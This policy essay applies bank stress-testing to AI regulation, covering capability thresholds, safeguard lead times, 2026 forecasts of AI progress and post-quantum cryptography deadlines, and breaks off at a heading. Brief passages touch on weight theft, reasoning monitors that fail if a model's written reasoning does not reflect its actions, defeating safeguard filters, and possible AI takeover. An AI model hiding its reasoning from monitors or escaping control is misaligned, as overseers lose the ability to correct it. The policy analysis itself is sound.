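# Writing regulatory stress scenarios for AI capabilities that do not yet exist

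## How bank stress tests work and what an AI capability threshold is

In a bank stress test, a regulator invents a severe recession, estimates its effect on each large bank, and uses the estimate to set the bank's capital requirement. The United States ran its first stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis, and has since made the tests a permanent part of bank regulation. Their main appeal is that banks have to prepare for losses before they occur.

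Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar timing problem. Developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, release new models several times a year, and some of the protections needed for a dangerous model take longer than that to build. A regulator might therefore borrow the stress-test method by describing a severe but plausible course of AI progress and requiring developers to be ready for the abilities that models would have at the end of it.

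Stress tests are much older than bank regulation. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, says engineers have used them since the sixteenth century to find out whether a structure would survive a storm or an earthquake, and government agencies now run versions for airport emergencies, nuclear accidents and pandemics. Van Loo says these exercises suit threats that leave too little time to act once they appear. However, they often lead to nothing. In 2019 the US health department had hundreds of officials role-play a pandemic that would kill 110 million people, and found critical shortcomings. Van Loo cites this as a case of agencies ignoring the warnings. The bank test differs because a bad result changes what the bank may legally do with its money.

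### One bank, from scenario to requirement

In banking, capital means the shareholders' stake. Nobody can demand it back, so when borrowers default, the losses come out of that stake rather than out of deposits. Regulators measure capital as the ratio of common equity tier 1 capital, which is essentially shareholders' equity, to the bank's assets, weighted by how risky the regulator judges each type to be. The weights are 0 percent for Treasury securities, 50 percent for most mortgages and 100 percent for most corporate loans, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026).

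Suppose a hypothetical bank has $60 billion of corporate loans, $80 billion of mortgages and $30 billion of Treasury securities. With risk weights of 100, 50 and 0 percent, its risk-weighted assets are 60 + 40 + 0 = $100 billion. If it has $12 billion of capital, its capital ratio is 12 percent.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, starts by publishing a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that February, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent. The scenario runs quarter by quarter for a little over two years, and all 32 banks tested that year faced the same recession. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock. The Federal Reserve follows written guidance on how far some of the variables should move,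 so it does not choose the severity freely each year.

Each bank gives the Federal Reserve detailed data on its finances and risks, and the Fed runs the data through its own models. A mortgage model, for instance, might link unemployment and house prices to the share of borrowers who stop paying and the amount a lender recovers by selling the house. Suppose the models project that the invented bank will lose $5 billion on corporate loans, $2 billion on mortgages and $1 billion on everything else in the first year. The bank also takes in $5 billion after costs that year, so its capital falls by the difference, $3 billion, and its capital ratio drops from 12 percent to 9. A real calculation would also allow for tax and for changes in the size of the loan book.

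Losses shrink in later quarters and the ratio rises again, but the Federal Reserve uses the lowest ratio in any quarter as the bank's result, because a bank that runs out of capital in month twelve cannot use profits it would have made in month twenty. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected nearly $708 billion of losses across the 32 banks in that year's test. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent and recovered to 12.7 percent by the end of the scenario, so a regulator who looked only at the end would have missed most of the decline.

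The drop then goes into a formula, which stands in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the official collection of US agency rules:

*Stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends, or 2.5 percent, whichever is larger.*

The dividends are four quarters of planned payments to ordinary shareholders, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The formula adds them separately because the projection includes no dividend payments. If the invented bank plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends, its buffer is 12 − 9 + 0.5 = 3.5 percent.

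Every large bank must also meet a minimum of 4.5 percent, so the invented bank's full requirement is 4.5 + 3.5 = 8 percent. The buffer is sized so that a bank that enters the recession with exactly 8 percent, loses 3 points and pays half a point in dividends still meets the 4.5 percent minimum. The invented bank has 12 percent, four points more than it needs. If it fell below 8 percent, it could stay open but would face automatic limits on payouts to shareholders and on bonuses, as the Federal Reserve (2025) explained when it announced that year's requirements. Before the buffer becomes final, the bank can ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, or it can cut its dividend. Cutting the dividend from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion would lower the buffer to 3.2 percent.

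If the invented bank's ratio had fallen only to 11 percent, the formula would have given 12 − 11 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the floor would have raised that to 2.5 percent. Many real banks are at this floor. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) covers 33 banks, and 14 of them have a buffer of exactly 2.5 percent, two of those only because they have not yet received a buffer based on a test. For a bank at the floor, a slightly better or worse test result may not change the buffer. At the other end, DB USA, the American arm of Deutsche Bank, has a buffer of 11.5 percent. The eight largest and most interconnected American banks carry a further surcharge of at least one percentage point, which is why JPMorgan Chase, with a buffer at the floor, still has a total requirement of 11.5 percent.

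The formula and the floor still hold, but the 2026 test did not set any bank's requirement, because the Federal Reserve voted in February 2026 to leave existing buffers alone until 2027 while it takes public comments on its models. On September 30, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes meant to make requirements less volatile. Beginning with the 2028 cycle, it will average a bank's results from its two most recent tests. Its 2025 proposal, *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, would average the two projected declines and then add the dividends. If the invented bank's ratio had fallen by 2 points in last year's test and 3 in this year's, its buffer would be 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 percent instead of 3.5.

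### Why the 2009 test worked

The first stress test, in the spring of 2009, reassured investors after earlier and more expensive efforts had not. Since the previous autumn, the government had put tens of billions of dollars into banks that passed a conventional check of their current viability, but investors remained nervous. *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2021) attributes the difference to a change in the question supervisors asked. In 2009, supervisors asked what each bank would need to survive if the crisis got worse, rather than whether its current balance sheet was sound, and they gave a credible figure in answer.

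Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, regards the money behind the exercise as critical. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalize any bank that the test found short and that could not raise enough from private investors. Bank regulators hesitate to publish bad news about a bank when they cannot contain the fallout, since the news may itself make things worse. Because the money was available, the regulators running this test could be strict. They also had an easier time writing the scenario than their successors have had, because they could base it on hardships that the economy was already going through.

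It is hard to say how much the test contributed to the recovery in confidence, because other rescue measures were under way at the same time. Judge's point holds either way. A regulator with no way to deal with a failed test has a reason to make the test easy, and an AI regulator would have the same reason if it had no plan for a developer that proved unready.

### Stress scenarios, forecasts and worst cases

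People use "scenario" for several things that a regulator has to keep apart. The table applies each to the invented bank.

| Kind | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Unemployment will be 4.5 percent next year | States what the forecaster expects, and turns out right or wrong |
| Baseline path | Unemployment stays near 4.5 percent throughout | Gives the expected course, against which to compare the severe one |
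| Stress scenario | Suppose unemployment rises to 10 percent | Tests the bank against severe but plausible events; can set its buffer |
| Exploratory scenario | Suppose several large hedge funds collapse in one week | Teaches the regulator about a risk; no pass mark and no direct effect on the buffer |
| Worst case | Suppose every borrower defaults | Marks the outer limit of harm; too extreme to set a buffer |
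| Reverse stress test | What could take the bank from 12 percent to 4.5? | Starts from failure and looks for conditions that would cause it |

The most troublesome distinction is between a stress scenario and a forecast. Suppose that American unemployment stays below 5 percent until the spring of 2028, when the 2026 scenario runs out. Someone who had forecast 10 percent would have been badly wrong. The Federal Reserve would not have been, because it claimed only that this bank's ratio would fall by so many points if unemployment went to 10 percent and property prices collapsed. It describes the test as "not designed or intended to be predictive" of economic conditions. Feldberg and Metrick compare stress tests in normal times to fire drills, which can succeed whether or not there is a fire that year.

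Scenarios can still fail. A recession of roughly the assumed size might cost banks twice what the models projected, or banks might get into trouble in a way the scenario left out. The Levy Economics Institute criticizes the current test for such an omission. The Federal Reserve assumes that interest rates fall as unemployment rises, so it never examines a recession in which rates stay high and the bonds that banks bought when rates were low lose value. One can judge that criticism on its merits without waiting for such a recession. Likewise, a run of quiet years is no evidence that a scenario was good.

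In the worst case, the invented bank loses everything it has lent, and it could protect against that only by funding every loan with shareholders' money. Banks could then do very little lending from deposits, which is most of what they are for. So someone has to choose a scenario less severe than the worst case. Evidence alone can't settle how severe it should be, because that depends on how much safety the public wants and what it will give up to get it.

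When a stress test result costs banks money, the regulator must be able to defend every assumption, which favors familiar recessions over strange ones. Exploratory scenarios face less of this pressure. Feldberg and Metrick propose that supervisors focus on risks to the whole system, while banks' own tests play a larger part in deciding how much capital each bank needs. The supervisors' scenarios could then be "very scary and tough." Both the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve have run exploratory scenarios alongside their main tests.

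A reverse stress test is useful when the regulator doubts that it can think of the right scenarios itself. In the European Central Bank's 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, each bank has to find events that would lower its capital ratio by three percentage points. A bank may discover that it depends on a country or supplier whose failure nobody had thought to include in a scenario. However, the exercise is a poor way to set a capital requirement, because the regulator has fixed the size of the loss in advance.

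### Evaluations, safeguards and thresholds

The nearest thing AI regulators have to a capital ratio is a test of what a model can do, together with a rule about what should follow from the result.

The test is a capability evaluation. Evaluators might test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by building a copy of a company's computer network, giving the model the software that a human attacker would use, and recording how far it gets without help. They might test whether it could help make a biological weapon by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks, letting half the novices consult the model, and comparing the two groups. Either result is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, such as the time an expert needs for the same task.

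Evaluators learn more from a success in such a test than from a failure. Breaking into the network proves that the model can break into that network, while a failure shows only that it did not succeed with those tools, those instructions and that number of attempts. Another team may get better results from the same model a month later by giving it better software or more time, so it is safer to read a score as the least that the model can do.

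A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. A developer can limit who has access, monitor use for signs of abuse, train the model to refuse certain requests, or protect its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Protecting the weights is especially important because anyone who steals them can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or cut off access.

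Safeguards differ in lead time, the time from starting work on one to having it in place. A developer can close an abusive account in minutes and might add a filter for dangerous requests in weeks. Protecting model weights from a well-funded foreign intelligence service may require replacing hardware, vetting staff and changing how hundreds of researchers work, which could take many months, perhaps years.

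A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability, tested by evaluation, at which the developer must apply stated safeguards. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, the developer might have to protect its weights to a specified standard and check the identity of customers who want full access. Several developers have included such thresholds in their own safety policies. A model can cross a threshold without anyone having misused it, and crossing one does not by itself require the developer to withdraw the model.

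The dangerous ability corresponds to the loan losses in a bank stress test, and the safeguards correspond to the capital. The Federal Reserve can subtract loan losses from capital because both are sums of money. The comparison is helpful only up to this point, because an ability such as carrying out a cyberattack and a safeguard such as a monitoring system have no common unit. Whoever writes the AI rule has to argue, in words or from further tests, that a given safeguard is enough for a given ability.

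Capability evaluations also differ from stress tests in that they measure a present condition. Van Loo offers a medical comparison: a cardiologist can analyze a patient's blood, which shows the patient's present condition, or put the patient on a treadmill and keep raising the speed. A capability evaluation is closer to the blood analysis. Even when evaluators do it well, they learn about the current model but little about whether the developer could cope with a much more capable one next year.

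### When the test result comes too late

Suppose a rule requires strong protection of a model's weights once an evaluation shows that the model is over the threshold. The developer runs evaluations every six months, takes one month to confirm a positive result, and needs nine months to put the protection in place. These figures are invented, but the order of events does not depend on them.

| Month | Event | Are the weights protected? |
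|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluators find the developer's best model below the threshold | No, and the rule does not require it |
| 4 | The developer finishes a new model that has the dangerous ability; nobody knows this yet | No |
| 6 | Evaluators test the new model, and it scores above the threshold | No |
| 7 | Evaluators confirm the result, and work on the protection begins | No |
| 16 | The developer completes the protection | Yes |

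Everyone here has obeyed the rule, but the developer still has a dangerous model with poorly protected weights for twelve months. Slow testing accounts for three of those months, and the lead time for protecting the weights accounts for the other nine. More frequent evaluations would therefore help only a little. Even if the evaluators had tested the model on the day its training ended and confirmed the result overnight, the gap would still have been nine months. To have the protection ready by month 4, the developer would have had to start nine months earlier, five months before the evaluation that correctly found it had no dangerous model.

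The developer might answer that it would not release the model until the protection was ready. This would address misuse by customers, costing the company revenue without making the public less safe. But it would not prevent theft, since a thief can take the weights of an unreleased model, or harm that the model might do while the developer's own staff are using it. It also relies on the company to withhold a finished product for most of a year while competitors sell theirs.

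How much the delay matters depends on the safeguard. A developer can wait for the test result before installing a filter that takes a week, but protection that takes nine months to build needs an earlier trigger. This is usually an early-warning threshold, a lower level of ability at which the work has to begin. Suppose the best models gain 2 points a month on the network test, and the developer needs three months to detect and confirm that a model has crossed the warning threshold, then nine to build the protection. The threshold must then sit 24 points below the dangerous level, and that margin is enough only if progress does not speed up. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, models cover the 24 points in six months, and the protection arrives six months late.

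## The argument for basing requirements on projected capabilities

An early-warning threshold starts work on safeguards sooner, but only after an existing model reaches a given score. A regulator could remove that wait by publishing a severe path of AI progress and requiring developers to start on the safeguards that the projected capabilities call for. For a safeguard that takes *L* months to build, the regulator in month *t* would use the capability projected for month *t* + *L*. Protecting model weights takes nine months in the example above, so the regulator would look nine months ahead.

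The case for such a rule rests on four premises:

1. Safeguards take longer to build than the time between the detection of a dangerous capability and its first harmful use.
2. Progress is predictable enough for a scenario to carry information.
3. Acting too early costs less than acting too late, or the regulator can undo it.
4. A regulator can specify the requirement without knowing what the future model looks like.

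A regulator has to make the argument separately for each safeguard, because its premises may hold for one but not another. For example, protecting a model's weights and withholding a finished model differ greatly in how much is lost if the danger never comes.

### How quickly harm follows a new ability

Let *U* be the number of months between the detection of a dangerous ability and its first harmful use. If work on the safeguard starts at detection and has a lead time of *L* months, the public is unprotected for *L* − *U* months. When the lead time is nine months and misuse begins after three, that gap is six months. If misuse begins after twelve months instead, the safeguard is ready three months early, and the regulator can wait for the evaluation.

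In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect a large *U*. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags far behind invention where safety matters.

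This argument is persuasive for effects that need many people's cooperation. A drug company can't sell a new drug until regulators approve it, however quickly an AI model found it. But someone who steals a model's weights needs nobody's approval, and neither does a small group that uses a model to break into a company's network. For harms like these, *U* could be weeks. Other harms fall in between. A group with a plan for a biological weapon, for example, still has to do the laboratory work.

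Organizations that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to adopt safeguards. A hospital that takes three years to adopt a new AI tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable software. If *L* and *U* both grow, the gap between them could widen or narrow. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central, which is hard to do at short notice. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That limits what rules for developers can achieve, because a developer cannot guard weights that another company has published. Their position therefore seems a better argument for extending early preparation beyond developers than for delaying it.

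### How far forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revises its predictions every few months, so readers can easily track its errors. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own date by a similar amount (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group defines this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) made their dates slightly earlier and were somewhat more confident, because they had better models and evidence.

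Less than three months later, the group changed its views much more. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

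The forecasters then revised their dates for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. By November 10, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

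Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Forecasters often do badly over ten years, but this miss came within three months, which is more worrying for a regulator because protecting the weights in the example takes nine months. The miss may be smaller than it looks, because METR would not be surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

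The new forecasts don't agree with each other either. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and their central dates for the automated researcher run from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to the METR report. The researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and many others were skeptical. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If this gap persists, forecasts that extrapolate from coding will predict the automated researcher too early.

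Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but also expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies mostly expected too much, though not by a lot, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, meant to continue the trend, also turned out too low. A regulator could allow for this by assuming faster progress than the typical forecast, though the next error may go the other way.

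A defender of stress scenarios can accept all of this, because an AI regulator would need a plausible range of progress, not a correct date. The Federal Reserve tests banks against 10 percent unemployment without predicting it. The August forecast looks better by this standard. Suppose the regulator had chosen as its severe path the speed-up that Kokotajlo's model gave a 5 percent chance of exceeding. That path would still have fallen short of 1.7, which the model gave less than a 4 percent chance. But a developer that had prepared for that path would have been readier than one that had prepared for the median.

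This reply works only if the range excludes something. If the plausible outcomes for the next nine months included everything from no progress to AI that outdoes every expert, the severe end would make all safeguards due at once, and the regulator still wouldn't know which to build first. Forecasters also disagree far more about the next five years than about the next nine months, so a scenario gives the regulator the least information about the safeguards that most need an early start. For those, the regulator may do better to drop the scenario and require work to begin now.

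### What it costs to be early

The comparison between acting early and acting late has a simple form. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous ability leads to harm before a safeguard begun at detection would be ready, *H* the harm in that case, and *c* the extra cost of starting early. If the safeguard works, an early start pays when

*p* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose that starting weight protection a year early costs a developer $100 million, and that a theft of the weights would do $5 billion of damage. Starting early is then worth the cost if it has more than a 2 percent chance of preventing a theft. A regulator could require 50 early starts, 49 of them unnecessary, and the $5 billion of damage prevented by the other one would cover the cost of all 50.

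The answer changes when the safeguard is to keep a finished model from the public, because *c* then includes everything people would have done with it. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They point to the resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers. If a city keeps such cars out for five years, it can change the rule afterward, but it cannot undo the crashes they would have prevented. Reversing a rule often doesn't reverse the losses it caused. A developer can lift an access limit in a day but cannot recover the money it spent on secure hardware.

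Lifland and colleagues assess *H* very differently. They think developers are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make its aims match what people intend), and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one and perhaps the weights too. They want the industry to pause or at least slow down. If *H* includes the loss of human control over AI, almost any value of *p* satisfies the inequality. But the inequality then justifies every conceivable safeguard, so it gives a regulator little help in choosing among them.

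The two camps are unlikely to agree on *H* soon, so a regulator could begin with safeguards that make sense on either view. Better protection of model weights takes nothing away from the public, and a developer has a commercial reason to want it. A long delay to release makes sense only to people who already accept a large *H*.

### Writing a rule for a model nobody has seen

Bank regulators know how a recession affects a bank, but AI regulators have to specify a safeguard without knowing how next year's model will work or how people will misuse it.

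Some safeguards depend less than others on what future models will be like. A model's weights are files, whatever the model can do, and how well they need guarding depends on who wants them and how much that person can spend. Without knowing anything about the model, a regulator could require that by January 2028 a developer's weights withstand attempted theft by a well-funded criminal group. By contrast, a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misuse is useful only while models reason in writing, and only if the writing reflects what they go on to do. A rule requiring such a system could become pointless with the next change in model design.

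The regulator might instead require a result, such as detecting nine of every ten attempts at misuse, and let the developer choose the method. This rule would still apply if the design changed. However, the developer would have to show, before the model exists, that its system will meet that target, so the difficulty moves from writing the rule to proving compliance. The premise holds best for safeguards that are separate from the model. Some of these are outside the developer's control, such as faster repair of the software that AI-assisted attackers would exploit.

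### A deadline for a machine nobody had built

Governments already have a rule of this kind. Most secure connections on the internet rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key (key establishment) and lets a computer check that a program or message comes from its claimed sender (a digital signature). The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, are safe because ordinary computers cannot solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described how a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) notes that nobody has yet built such a machine.

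Preparation can't wait for it, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". In terms of the earlier notation, *U* is negative: the harmful use begins years before the ability does. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has put the consequence into an inequality. If *x* is the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years that migration to new methods takes, and *z* the number of years until the machine arrives, then there is a problem whenever

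*x* + *y* > *z*.

If records must stay secret for ten years and migration takes another ten, even an organization that starts today could have secrets exposed too early if the machine arrives within twenty years. Estimates of *z*, the time until it arrives, vary widely. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from Microsoft that it could be within five years. EconoTimes mentions forecasts of five to seven years alongside the cryptographer Adam Back's 20 to 40. Yet any estimate up to twenty years is a reason to start now. This example best supports the reply about plausible ranges, since only someone confident that the machine is more than two decades away could justify waiting.

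The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption also fell. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine with 20 million qubits, its basic units of information, could break a standard 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney cut the figure to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He did not assume better hardware, so the reduction came entirely from better methods. Engineers kept improving the machines over the same period.

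The deadlines came before most of this. In 2022 a presidential memorandum set 2035 as the government-wide target. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal encryption standards, published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024 and built its timetable around the same outer date. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan in October 2026. NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030, meaning people may still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. According to EconoTimes, the five years in between are there because lower-risk systems and older technology need more time. The interval therefore reflects how long people take to migrate, not when anyone expects a quantum computer that can break the old methods. NIST's 2024 draft had deprecated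 only the weaker keys after 2030, but the final version covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for military and intelligence systems. Its 2022 schedule also aimed for 2035, but deadlines varied by type of equipment. Routers and similar network gear were due to switch fully by 2030, and operating systems by 2033. Equipment needs an early date if it takes a long time to replace or if new methods for it are already available.

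On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an order that brought the dates for the most important civilian systems forward by four to five years, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. The order covers systems that agencies designate as high-value assets and systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. It leaves national security systems on their own schedule. Agencies have some freedom in deciding what counts as a high-value asset, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. Coker also lists deadlines that other governments and companies have set.

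| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, most important systems | Quantum-resistant key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | Quantum-resistant digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST standards | Old methods only at the user's own risk | After 2030 |
| Everyone who follows NIST standards | No use of the old methods | After 2035 |
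| Canada, Australia, Japan, UK | Milestones for critical government systems | Between 2028 and 2030 |
| Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft | Full migration | 2029 |

It is unclear whether agencies can meet these dates. NIST estimates that adopting the new methods across deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, which would be 2034 at the earliest, counting from the 2024 standards. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2030 deadline applies only to the most important systems, but NIST itself wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin". The early deadline also had not by itself led agencies to prepare early. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed three preparatory practices at 24 agencies and found none that had fully addressed all three, EconoTimes reports. Some lacked a complete inventory of their systems, and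 some lacked staff who understood cryptography.

The cost of being early is fairly modest here. In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the government's priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. If the quantum computer is never built, agencies will have spent that money and their systems may run a bit slower, but nobody will have gone without an important technology.

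The rule is clear mostly because of Shor's algorithm. Cryptographers know from it exactly which calculations a quantum computer would make easy, so they could identify the vulnerable systems and look for replacements decades ahead of the machine, though they have known much less about when to expect it. Nobody has a comparable description of what next year's AI models will make easy. An AI regulator would know roughly when to expect trouble but much less about what kind.

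### A safeguard that failed in advance

Even with Shor's algorithm to guide them, cryptographers have chosen replacements that turned out to be weak. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate in a second round of NIST standards, and experts had examined it for years. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in it. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and cut HAWK's key strength in half. Key strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Halving the strength of a key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break therefore leaves only 2⁶⁴ steps, which a well-equipped attacker can manage.

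The attack exploited a symmetry in HAWK's structure that nobody had noticed, and it did not need a quantum computer. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), it recovered a key in three hours and 42 minutes on a single server, for a small version of the scheme that serves as a challenge for attackers. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition, as Developpez.com reported in *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*. Two researchers in Belgium had already broken another candidate, SIKE, in 2022, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

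The failure did little damage because no real system used HAWK and the attack does not extend to NIST's other signature candidates. It is fair to say that the competition worked. But if a regulator in 2025 had required agencies to adopt HAWK by the following summer, the agencies would have replaced signatures that only a future machine could forge with signatures that any good server might soon forge. The inequality about early starts does not cover this case because it applies only if the safeguard works. Acting early can do harm if it commits everyone to a defense that few people have tried to break.

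HAWK also failed because of AI progress, so it is a closer analogy than most from other industries. A regulator that picks a safeguard for the models of 2028 has to ask whether those models, or people using them, could defeat it. A filter that stops every current method of extracting dangerous instructions may not stop methods that a later model invents.

The standards that NIST did adopt have held up so far. In December 2026 Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main standards for key establishment (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA). *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack is far from practical and the standards remain secure. Anthropic's research still became part of a dispute about urgency. The NSA called for faster migration, while critics replied that the findings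 do not threaten the standards in use (Brooks, *NSA Urges Post-Quantum Migration as Crypto Debate Intensifies*, 2026). Both could be right, since the old methods need replacing even if the new ones are imperfect.

Cryptographers can limit the damage if a replacement fails by using methods that rest on different mathematics. NIST's third standard, SLH-DSA, does not use lattices, so agencies would still have a way to sign after a break in lattice mathematics. Cryptographers can also run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST allows this for particularly sensitive systems, although it requires more computing and adds complexity.

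A rule for AI developers could copy both by setting a date by which weights must withstand a specified kind of thief and requiring two protections that do not share a weakness. The regulator would keep the list of acceptable protections separate from the deadline. It could then remove a protection from the list, as NIST's competition lost HAWK, without giving developers a reason to stop work on the rest.

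## How severe a scenario should be

A regulator writing a stress scenario for AI developers has to assume how far capabilities will advance, as well as when. NIST could base its encryption timetable on a date because cryptographers already knew what a quantum computer would be able to break. If the severe scenario assumes progress that is too slow, developers will prepare only for models they already expected to build, but if it assumes progress that is too fast, they will have to put every safeguard in place at once. Bank regulators make a similar choice every year and base most of it on past recessions.

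### How the Federal Reserve turns "severe" into numbers

The Federal Reserve designs its stress scenarios by starting with unemployment and then setting the other variables. Unemployment rises in every recession and is probably the best single summary of how bad one is, according to the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019). In the four severe US recessions of the half-century before that document, unemployment rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and in the latest three it reached between 9 and 11 percent.

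The Federal Reserve bases its rule for the scenario on this record. Unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, typically by about 4. If that would leave it below 10 percent, the Federal Reserve will usually raise the peak to at least 10 percent, the average level reached in the latest three severe recessions. The first row below is the 2026 scenario, and the other two are invented.

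| Unemployment at the start | Rise | Peak | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | 5.5 points | 10 percent | Even a 5-point rise would stop short of 10 |
| 7 percent | 4 points | 11 percent | The typical rise already goes past 10 |
| 9 percent, with the economy recovering | 3 points | 12 percent | The 2019 amendment allows a smaller rise |

The 2019 amendment covers the period just after a recession. The Federal Reserve now expects to raise unemployment by less than 4 points in the scenario when unemployment starts high, the labor market is getting stronger, and banks have taken or are taking heavy loan losses from the earlier rise. Those bad loans are leaving the banks' books, so a scenario with a full-sized recession would count some losses the banks have already absorbed. A 3-point rise is still about as large as the rise in half of the severe recessions.

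House prices follow a similar rule. The ratio of house prices to income per person falls by 25 percent or to its low point in the Great Recession, whichever is the larger fall. As with unemployment, the level that the variable must reach matters most when times are good, and the minimum change matters most when they are already bad.

The Federal Reserve relied on judgment for many other variables until it proposed numerical guides in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Under these guides, stock prices would fall by 50 percent, give or take 10 percentage points, and commercial property prices would fall by 30 to 45 percent. The VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, would peak between 65 and 75, or 10 points above its starting value if that is higher.

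The property range shows how the staff arrive at such figures. They centered it near 39 percent, the fall in commercial property prices during the 2007–2009 crisis. They based the lower end on the typical four-year price rise in the latest upswing, about 30 percent, reasoning that a large rise can unwind. The upper end is close to the 43 percent rise between 2011 and 2015. It exceeds any fall in the crisis because the Federal Reserve wants room to go "somewhat beyond historical experiences" when conditions warrant it. For stocks, the staff considered a wider range of 35 to 65 percent but rejected it because the United States has not seen a 65 percent fall since the Second World War, and a 35 percent fall might look too mild to be credible in uncertain times.

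The final rules of September 2026 include the new scenario framework and largely match the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍's report in the Chinese financial press, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The ranges above are the proposed ones. The Federal Reserve's board approved the reforms by six votes to one and will ask for public comment on scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and with them the banks' ability to withstand losses.

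### The 2026 scenario in figures

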